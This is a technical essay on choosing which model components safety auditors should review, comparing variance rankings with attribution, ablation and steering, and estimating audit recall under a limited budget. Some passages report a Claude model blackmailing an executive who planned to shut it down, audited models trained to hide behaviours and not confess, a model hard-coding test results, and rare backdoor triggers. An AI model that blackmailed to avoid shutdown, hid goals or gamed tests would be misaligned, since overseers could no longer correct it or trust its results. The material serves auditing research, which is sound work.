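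Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues ablated the direction with the highest variance at one place in a model by replacing its strength with values from other inputs. After the first token, this had no functional effect. Yet an ordinary SAE had assigned 593 latents to that direction, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. At a minute per latent, a reviewer would need almost ten hours to read the 593. Matryoshka SAEs also show a mismatch between variance and influence on behaviour, since they explain slightly less variance than ordinary SAEs but can preserve the model's predictions about as well.

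### The Jacobian lens

The most detailed evidence that low-variance components can have large effects comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers studied Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, rather than directions with high variance. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix that describes how each output of a function responds to a small change in each input.

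1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer and a token. Compute how a tiny change in the activation there would change the final layer's activation at the same token and at every later one. Each answer is a Jacobian matrix, with as many rows and columns as the activation has entries.
2. Average these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix W, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Each row of WJ is a direction in the original layer for one token.

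The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors. Averaging matters because the slopes from a single text also reflect what the model is doing with a concept at that moment. To read an activation h, they compute WJh, with a rescaling step before W, and list the highest-scoring tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last layer. The two methods agree in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results earlier in the model.

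The toy layer shows why such a direction can have little variance. The slopes of its output are the sensitivities 0.01, 0.5 and 2, which give the direction (0.005, 0.243, 0.970) when scaled to length one. Only the component of an activation change along this direction affects the output. Yet the direction has 0.5% of the total variance, because it is almost perpendicular to A.

### How much variance the workspace holds

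Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the J-lens vectors overlap and can span the whole space. Unrestricted combinations of them could therefore reconstruct any activation, and measuring how much variance they hold would not be useful. The researchers defined the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. They chose this limit by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at around 25 in the middle layers.

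At those layers, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of vectors from a random set of equal size. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and omits the comparison with random directions. The share depends on the limit of about 25, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary.

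The paper compares this small set of representations to the global workspace, which a theory of human consciousness describes as a shared space of limited capacity that many parts of the brain can access. A reviewer can set the analogy aside and consider only how much the model's behaviour depends on the J-space and how much on the rest.

The researchers tested this by splitting the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapping one part at a time with the same part of another concept's representation. In one task, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed its answer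 from "8" to "6". The table shows how often each swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in the first task, and how often it made the new answer the most likely one in the second.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Answering in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
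| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and typically about 10–15% in the second. In the last row, the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers. This almost eliminated the remainder's effect, so most of that effect had come through the J-space.

The first column shows a difference in sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as influence. The researchers scaled every change in that task to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the scaling made it almost four times its usual size relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of equal-sized changes in two directions and don't measure how much each part contributes at its usual size.

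The researchers also measured sensitivity from the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified individual neurons' output directions about as much as random ones. If a tenfold difference in sensitivity persisted to the output, it would make up for a hundredfold difference in variance. These results are hard to reconcile with the uniform sensitivity that *Variance Is Not Importance* reported for GPT-2, though the models and measurements differ.

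### What the model loses without it

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. Heavier ablations covered more layers.

Even the heaviest version of the ablation had almost no effect on several of the 14 tasks, including answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Scores on two-step questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Scores for summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets all fell well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps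 because it then had less to keep track of internally. The ablation changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary text far less than it changed its answers to the two-step questions.

The effect of a single vector can also depend on the task. The researchers gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's J-lens vector for another's. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the lens readings for all these tasks. A component can therefore be about equally present in the activations across tasks but have a decisive effect on one behaviour and none on another, so no single variance ranking can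 match the damage ranking for both behaviours.

One experiment tested for blackmail, the kind of behaviour that safety reviewers look for. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Vectors that make up a small part of the activations therefore helped prevent a serious failure.

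### Objections to the workspace results

The naming test is partly circular because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, so adding one should change the word. The two-step questions avoid this because the model never says "spider" or "ant". Exchanging the middle step also took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than exchanging the answer. If the vector for "spider" worked by containing a bit of the answer "8", both exchanges would take effect at the same depth.

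The blackmail result is harder to interpret. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake" as it reasons, and a model that hasn't written that a scenario is fake may act differently. The share of runs in which it said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Removing the vector could therefore have changed the model's behaviour by changing its written reasoning, rather than by changing a belief it hadn't written down.

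The lens is also an approximation. It relies on slopes, which describe small changes, and Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't measure effects outside this approximation. It has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may have none. Averaging over many texts produces some noisy directions, and an ablation that uses them will miss part of a concept and damage something else. Shi and colleagues also note that Anthropic published the report itself, using models that others can't inspect, and say that they found no replication. However, outside researchers with an advance draft reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

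The result shows that most of the variance can lie outside the part of the activations that matters most for a given behaviour, but a reviewer with a ranked list can't use it to tell where the J-lens vectors would come in a PCA ranking. The 10% describes a different handful of vectors on each token, while a principal component's share of the variance describes one fixed direction on all tokens. The J-lens vectors at the middle layers also spread over most of the available dimensions, so parts of them must lie along high-variance components as well as low-variance ones.

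The findings about SAEs are closer to a reviewer's situation. Only a small fraction of the SAE latents the researchers examined pointed along the J-space. Most of the others were low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. A model needs these to write fluent text, but they probably aren't what a safety reviewer hopes to find.

### The case for variance

Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another large bias, because many components are noise. Their simple network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect behaviour. A reviewer who gave every direction equal attention would spend almost all of their time on directions that have no effect.

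Variance measured for named concepts and close to the output can also be a good guide to influence on behaviour. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) used it to find shortcuts, which are irrelevant clues that a network relies on instead of the real evidence. ICON requires examples labelled for each concept that might be a shortcut. It divides a layer's variance among the concepts and the outcome, assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor, and reports how much is left unexplained.

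In their main test with a known shortcut, the researchers added a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained ten classifiers. The more a classifier's accuracy depended on the microscope, the larger the microscope's share of the variance in the final layer, relative to the other concepts. This share rose from about 0% to 43%. In the classifier trained without the microscope, the microscope's share in the last two layers stayed below 1%, even on test images where nearly every image with a microscope showed melanoma. Linear probes, which test only whether a concept can be read from the activations, wrongly put the microscope's share as high as 12%.

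Another test used brain scans to predict binge drinking. The classifier was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the final layer's variance to the person's sex than to any other concept. When Rane and colleagues retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, which supports ICON's result.

These successes depend on the layer. The final layer is the output, so any variance there is variance in the model's answer, and differences in sensitivity can't distort the ranking. In the early layers, the microscope accounted for variance in both the classifier that relied on it and the one that didn't, because it was in the images. Variance in an early layer reflects what information has come in, much of which may never affect the answer. The researchers therefore recommend following each concept through several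 layers instead of relying on one. For a language model, this suggests trusting a variance ranking more in the last few layers, although the evidence comes from image models.

ICON's simulations add little evidence that variance tracks influence on behaviour. The researchers defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changes when they intervene on the concept. The simulations therefore tested how well ICON estimates a variance share, and it was the most accurate of eight methods at most of the layers tested. They didn't test whether that share matches the concept's effect on behaviour. ICON also assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and it can't find a concept that nobody has labelled.

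### Choosing neurons without labels

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) gives more general evidence that activations alone contain information about which components matter. The researchers studied small networks with one hidden layer of 30 neurons and asked which neurons to keep, without using labels or measuring effects on the output.

Their method records only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, so each input produces a pattern of 30 signs. Keeping only some of the neurons gives shorter patterns. The method estimates the frequencies of the full patterns by dividing each short pattern's frequency equally among the full patterns that match it. The mapping entropy measures how far these estimates are from the true frequencies, and the method searches for the set of neurons with the lowest mapping entropy.

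The researchers compared these sets with random sets of the same size. On a task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, networks cut down to about 3 to 12 of the chosen neurons were usually much more accurate than most of the random ones. On a synthetic task, the advantage was also clearest for small sets and disappeared by 22 neurons. With only 30 neurons in total, any large set includes most of the useful ones.

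This is evidence for using activation statistics, but not for using variance. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons. The first is positive on half of the inputs and the second on 90%. If the method keeps only the second, it assumes that the first is positive half of the time, which is correct, so the mapping entropy is zero. If it keeps only the first, it makes the same assumption about the second, which is wrong, and the mapping entropy is 0.37. The method therefore keeps the second neuron, although the variance of its sign is only 0.36, compared with 1 for the first. Mele and colleagues report that on the synthetic task the method "does not select generic high-variance units". They compared it only with random choices, so it isn't clear whether it would do better than a variance ranking.

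### Variance as a limit on average effects

A reviewer can still use variance to decide what to leave out. By the formula, a component's mean squared effect can't exceed its variance times the square of the largest sensitivity in the layer. If no component in a layer has a sensitivity above 2, one with a variance of 0.0001 has a mean squared effect of at most 0.0004. A reviewer who can put a reasonable limit on sensitivity, for example by testing a sample of low-variance components, can skip the components with the lowest variance and state the largest mean squared effect each could have.

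The limit applies only to averages. A component that fires on one token in 100,000, with strength 3, has a variance of 0.00009 and falls below the cutoff. If its sensitivity is 2, it still changes the output by 6 each time it fires.

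## Ranking components by their effect on the output

To find a component that rarely fires but strongly affects the output when it does, a reviewer has to estimate or measure how the output changes when the component changes. The main methods, roughly in order of increasing compute, are gradient attribution, ablating each component, steering, and computing new directions that combine high variance with a strong influence on the output.

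With any of these methods, the ranking depends on how the reviewer averages over tokens. In the toy layer, the output is 0.01A + 0.5B + 2C, so removing a component changes the output by its strength times its coefficient.

| Component | Variance | Mean squared change in output | Typical change when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 9 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| C | about 0.009 | 0.036 | 6 |

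By variance, the order is A, B, C. By mean squared change it is B, C, A, and by typical change when active it is C, B, A. A has 92% of the variance but comes last in both effect rankings. A reviewer who wants to explain most of the output's variation should read B first, while one looking for rare, large effects should read C first. Both effect rankings come from the same measurements, so a reviewer can make both before deciding how to divide their time.

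### Gradient attribution

Let F be the output that the reviewer cares about, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of the activation. If removing a component would change the activation by Δ, the component's attribution is Δ · ∇F, which is how much F would change if the gradient stayed constant. For an SAE latent with strength z and decoder direction d, the attribution is −z(d · ∇F).

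One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for a text, and multiplication then gives a score for every component. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have up to 350,208 neurons in their feed-forward blocks. Scoring that many neurons on 1,000 texts takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while ablating each one separately on every text would take about 350 million forward passes.

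The strength and the slope have to be multiplied on each token before averaging. Suppose that on 1% of tokens a latent has strength 3 and the output's slope along its direction is 2, and that both are 0 on all other tokens. The average size of the latent's effect is 0.06, but multiplying the average strength by the average slope gives 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, which is a hundred times too small.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when averaged. In the toy layer, A and B are positive as often as negative, so their signed attributions average zero, and C would rank first with an average of only −0.006. Squaring the attributions before averaging gives the mean squared changes in the table.

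Attribution can be badly wrong when the edit is large and the output does not change linearly. Suppose the probability of an answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score, and one component adds 12 to the score, bringing it to 10 and the probability to 99.995%. Removing the component would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, a fall of 88 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at a score of 10, so attribution predicts a fall of 0.05 percentage points.

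Integrated gradients, a refinement of the method, averages the slope at several positions between the original activation and the edited one. In this example, using the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of 90 points. Measuring the score instead of the probability would also work, because the score changes by exactly 12.

The choice of attribution method affects the ranking. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of five models on six tasks, using both integrated gradients and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. On the same text, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The paper then listed the components that were among the top 10% on at least half of a task's texts. The two methods' lists for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured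 as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both came from integrated gradients.

### Comparing attribution with rankings by activity

Many researchers rank latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, without computing gradients. This can pick out the wrong latent. If two neurons always have the same value and the output depends only on the second, both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first has no effect on it. No statistic based only on the observed activations and outputs can distinguish them.

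In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen measured how much this matters in practice. They used SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B across eleven tasks, including recalling facts, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and made most of their measurements on another 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

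In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, an activity-based method, ranked one latent first for this kind of question, but removing that latent changed the probability only to 35.3%. Removing the latent ranked 23rd changed it to 40.3%, although this edit was a quarter of the size. The researchers chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

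Their broader test covered 28 model-task combinations. For each one, the researchers pushed activations along the direction of each candidate latent that FDFI had selected, and found which latent changed the output most per unit of steering. The table shows how often each ranking put that latent first.

| Ranked by | Small push | Push as large as the latent's maximum strength | Push five times as large |
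|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Coefficient of a linear probe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Random choice would be correct in about 3.3 of 28 cases. The perfect score for small pushes mainly confirms that the gradient was computed correctly, since a gradient is by definition the response to a small push. The other columns are more informative about real interventions. Attribution was right more than half the time at a latent's maximum natural strength, but hardly better than chance at five times that strength. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FDFI, because it had already been used to choose the candidates and was tested only on ordering them.

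Guo and colleagues also ablated single latents and checked whether each method predicted an increase or a decrease in the output. Gradients predicted the direction correctly for 91% to 97% of ablations that had any effect, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so for 17% to 35%. Many of the probe's errors occurred because it read only the last token of the prompt and so predicted no change for latents that were inactive there. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents. Gradients predicted the size of an effect less reliably. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

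In a final test, the researchers used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set as a group on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had larger average effects than FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but the average advantage over FDFI wasn't statistically clear. Attribution had a built-in advantage because the researchers chose its sets to maximise the estimated effect of this same ablation, which is also a good reason for reviewers to use it when they want to predict what an ablation will do.

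### Ablating each component

Ablation measures the change in the output directly, so it doesn't assume a constant slope, but it takes a separate run for each component on each text. The reviewer can avoid adding the SAE's errors by subtracting only the latent's contribution, zd, from the activation.

This precaution matters even for an SAE that explains nearly all of the variance. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) studies models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one model, OpenVLA, the SAE at layer 31 explained 99.5% of the variance, but replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the robot's success rate from 68% to 35%.

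Running the robot through whole tasks, even in simulation, is too slow for testing every latent. The researchers therefore used cheaper rankings to choose a few latents and ablated those one at a time. They first identified recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object, from the arm's movements and camera images, without using the SAE. They then compared four rankings:

- Event-aligned: latents whose strength spikes, rises or falls at these events.
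- Window-mean: latents with high average strength around the events.
- Task-mean: latents with high average strength over the whole task.
- Random: latents chosen from those that fire at least once and are not at the top of the other lists.

The experiments tested the top five latents from each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, a newer model. π0.5 has a backbone, which processes images and language, and an action expert, which produces the movements. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, with the range over four layers for each part of π0.5.

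| Part of the model | Success without ablation | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert | 96% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a latent's activity was a much better guide to its influence than the activity's average strength. The event-aligned list shared only 5% of its latents with either of the lists based on averages, which were almost identical to each other. So a ranking based on activity can find influential latents if it uses the right aspect of it. But the influence wasn't specific to the events. Ablating latents selected for one task did about as much damage on other tasks, which suggests that they contribute to movements many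 tasks share.

The action expert's results can't show which ranking is best, because ablating almost any highly ranked latent made the robot fail. In the backbone, no single ablation made much difference. Jin and colleagues suggest that changing the backbone's effect on behaviour may require editing several latents at once. Single ablations may also have made little difference because the backbone affects the movements only indirectly, through the action expert.

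Ablating one component at a time can miss important components because others may have the same effect. Suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1, and both components have strength 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero in an ablation ranking, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradient attribution also scores both at zero, because the output stays at 1 until a + b falls below 1. A reviewer can look for these components by ablating groups of similar latents, but testing every pair in a dictionary of 65,536 latents would take more than two billion ablations.

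A component can also score zero because the reviewer measured the wrong output. In π0.5's action expert, amplifying a randomly chosen latent by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but it still completed all 30 trials. A ranking based on success rate would put this latent near the bottom, even though it changes how the robot moves.

### Steering

Steering takes more work than a single ablation because the reviewer has to try several strengths, generate whole answers and judge them. Unlike ablation, it measures what a direction could do if it were stronger, whether or not ordinary text ever makes it that strong. In the toy layer, steering each component by the same amount would rank them by sensitivity (C, B, A), regardless of how much each one normally varies.

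Choosing latents with clear descriptions would avoid this work if those latents also steered the output well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared interpretability with usefulness for steering across 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For interpretability, a language model described each latent and then predicted which texts would activate it. For steering, a language model judged whether the steered answers expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

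The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.30, meaning that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and disappeared among those with more than 500. The study compared the average scores of whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within one dictionary are the best for steering.

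Wang, Hu and colleagues then ranked individual latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Each test takes one normal run and one edited run. Choosing latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, out of a maximum of 2. An earlier method that also uses the output reached 0.23–0.29. The new method's scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers kept the best of several subsets of latents for each SAE.

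Interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the percentage improvement from this selection. The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering latents. But a dictionary with a low initial steering score can more easily achieve a large percentage improvement, so correlating interpretability with the final scores would be a better test. The evidence for choosing latents by their effect on the output is stronger, because it improved the scores in all three models.

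### Weighting variance by sensitivity

A reviewer can also compute new directions, as in PCA, but rank them by their effect on the output. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, as before. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation on one token, and let M be the average of JᵀJ over tokens. For a direction v of length one, vᵀSv is the variance along v, and vᵀMv is the average squared change in the outputs per unit of movement along v. Because M uses squared slopes, slopes with opposite signs don't cancel as they do in the Jacobian lens, which averages J itself.

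The procedure ranks the eigenvectors of

S^(1/2) M S^(1/2)

by eigenvalue, where S^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is S. The reason for this formula is that any centred activation can be written as S^(1/2)u, where u has a variance of 1 in every direction. The derivative of the outputs with respect to u is J S^(1/2), and averaging its square gives the matrix above. Its eigenvalues therefore measure how much the outputs change for a movement of typical size.

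In the toy layer, the diagonal entries of this matrix are 0.01 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.036 for C, which are the mean squared changes in the first table. But the layer has only one output, so the matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2.296, and the corresponding eigenvector mixes all three components. If the layer had three outputs, 0.01A, 0.5B and 2C, the matrix would be diagonal, and the method would recover the components separately and rank them B, C, A.

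With one output, B accounts for 98% of the mixed component's squared weight. But if a reviewer sorted a million tokens by this component's strength, about 530 would have values above 6, and C would be active on about 500 of those. Based on the top texts, the component would seem to represent C, even though B accounts for nearly all of its variance.

Engineers have used the same idea since 1981, when Bruce Moore introduced balanced truncation for simplifying models of physical systems. Balanced truncation ranks directions by both how strongly the system's inputs excite them and how strongly they affect its outputs. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) extended the method to nonlinear systems by using the covariances of the system's states and gradients, which correspond to S and M. They did this because PCA discards low-variance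 disturbances in fluid flows that later grow to dominate the flow. They tested their method on a simulated jet with 100,000 variables.

They also proved that PCA's optimality has a counterpart for the output. If the activations are Gaussian and the reviewer keeps the first k components, the outputs can be predicted with a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and no other set of k components gives a smaller bound. To find these components, they factored S as XXᵀ and M as YYᵀ, then applied the Eckart–Young theorem to YᵀX instead of to the activations.

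Unlike PCA's ranking, this one doesn't depend on units. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its squared sensitivity by 100, so the product stays the same. But the components are not generally perpendicular. Each has one vector for measuring its strength in an activation and another for adding it back, and the two can point in quite different directions.

The Gaussian assumption can severely underestimate the effect of rare components. For example, the latent with strength 3 on 1% of tokens might have a slope of 2 on those tokens and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.09 and its average squared slope is 0.04, so their product is about 0.0036. Its actual mean squared effect is 0.36, a hundred times larger. The estimate is too low because computing S and M separately ignores that the latent's slope is nonzero exactly when it fires.

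Computing J in full takes one backward pass per output. Otto and colleagues instead take the gradient of a random combination of the outputs, which needs only one pass and still gives M on average. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied related measures from control theory to individual neurons, but only in networks with four and six hidden neurons.

### The Local Interaction Basis

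In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same decomposition on trained networks. They ran PCA on a layer's activations, rescaled each component to a variance of 1, and then found the directions with the strongest effect on the next layer. This amounts to using S^(1/2) M S^(1/2) with the next layer's components as the outputs. They worked backwards from the last layer, so each layer's directions depended on those chosen for the layer after it. A version that used the final layer's components as the outputs gave similar results.

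The method had some success on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, 14 of the PCA directions in the middle layer didn't seem to affect anything later, compared with three of the method's directions. In small image classifiers, the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting that direction to the correct value for each image raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier used it to tell animals from vehicles.

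On GPT-2, the method was hardly better than PCA. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found these too, and randomly chosen later directions were hard to interpret with either method. With both methods, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between neighbouring layers before the model's loss rose by 0.1, and the new method had only a slight and inconsistent advantage. Its main calculation took about 24 hours on one high-end GPU for 512,000 tokens.

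Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it can find at most one component per dimension, while language models may hold many more concepts in superposition. Weighting by sensitivity changes which directions come first, but it can't separate concepts that overlap. A reviewer of a language model is probably better off ranking the latents of an SAE by attribution or ablation.

### Effects that change with the prompt

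Even a carefully measured effect may apply only to the prompts in the sample. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the highest-scoring neurons differed greatly between texts. Neurons that were in the top 10% on at least half of a task's texts made up only about 4% of a typical text's top 10%. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the attribution method. But these larger components weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating the components that integrated gradients selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those it selected for other tasks.

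A single latent can also push the output in different directions on different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated each latent on up to 64 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens pointed in a consistent direction.

The researchers first examined latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such latents with enough data, from three types of SAE, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. About 19% had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and nearly all the rest showed no simple pattern. They also examined 239 latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, and found that only three had effects with a consistent direction.

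A latent can be important even if its effect on token scores has no consistent direction across prompts. For example, removing a latent that helps the model copy words should lower the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. In one SAE, Hoang and colleagues ablated nine latents without a consistent direction on a task in which the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity lowered it to 94% on average. If a reviewer averaged the changes in token scores over prompts before measuring their size, the changes could largely cancel, and the latents would rank too low. Measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging avoids this.

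## Dividing a limited review budget

Even with a good ranking, somebody has to read the components. An outside auditor might have one 40-hour week to look for dangerous behaviour in a language model, using an SAE with 65,536 latents, which is an ordinary size. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists public dictionaries for six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents each. At five minutes per latent, reading the auditor's whole dictionary would take about 5,460 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. In 40 hours, the auditor could read 480 latents.

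### What 40 hours can find

Suppose 10 of the latents matter, meaning reading any one of them would lead the auditor to a dangerous behaviour. If the auditor picks 480 latents at random, each latent has a 0.73% chance of being picked. The chance of reading at least one of the 10 that matter is 1 − (1 − 0.0073)¹⁰, or about 7%.

An automated screener improves these odds a lot. It could be a language model that looks at each latent's top texts and flags the suspicious ones. Say it flags 80% of the latents that matter (its sensitivity) and 1% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). The number of flags is then

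0.8 × 10 + 0.01 × 65,526 ≈ 8 + 655 = 663

Only about one flag in 83 is correct, because harmless latents are much more common than harmful ones. Even so, an auditor who reads a random 480 of the 663 flagged latents will find about 5.8 of the ten harmful ones on average.

Reducing false alarms would help more than raising sensitivity. A screener that caught all ten latents but still had a false-alarm rate of 1% would let the auditor find about 7.2 of them. One that caught only eight but had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag about 467 latents, few enough for the auditor to read them all and find the eight.

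A second screener with the same error rates also helps if the two make independent mistakes. About 6.4 of the latents that matter and 6.6 of the others would be flagged by both screeners, and the auditor could read all of them in about an hour. Spending the rest of the week on latents that only one screener flagged would raise the expected number of important latents found to about 7.5. Two language models that read the same texts will probably overlook many of the same latents, so the gain would be smaller. It is better to pair a screener that reads texts with one that uses different evidence, such as the effect of steering.

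### Recall at budget

Recall at budget is the share of the components worth finding that fall within the reviewed set. If R is the set of components worth finding and T is the set that people review, then

recall at budget = |R ∩ T| / |R|

where the bars count the members of a set. In the example, it averages 0.7% for random reading, 58% with one screener and 75% with two independent ones.

An auditor can't calculate this figure from the audit itself, because R is unknown. But it is possible to estimate it by planting behaviours:

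1. Train several copies of the model to have one unusual behaviour each, and leave a few copies clean.
2. For each planted behaviour, use ablation or steering to identify the latents that produce it.
3. Give the copies to someone who doesn't know the answers, and have them rank the latents exactly as in the real audit.
4. Count how many of the known latents come within the budget. Use the clean copies to measure false alarms.

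The estimate is imprecise unless there are many planted behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's long-run success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 35 successes out of 50, the interval would be about 55% to 82%.

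How a behaviour is planted also affects how often it is found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught some models with documents describing the behaviour and others with conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the auditing tools they tested, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. A recall figure from one training method could therefore be off by a factor of two for another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

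Recall at budget also overstates what an audit finds when the reader doesn't recognise that a latent matters. If the reviewed set contains 58% of the latents that matter and the reader recognises three quarters of those, the audit finds about 43%. In one *AuditBench* case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

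### Why a rare trigger sinks

Some of the most worrying behaviours depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, that almost never occurs in ordinary text. Any ranking that averages over ordinary text will put the trigger's latent far down the list. The table compares such a latent with one for commas.

| | Trigger latent | Comma latent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% |
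| Strength when it fires | 20 | 1 |
| Change in output when it fires | 10 | 0.01 |
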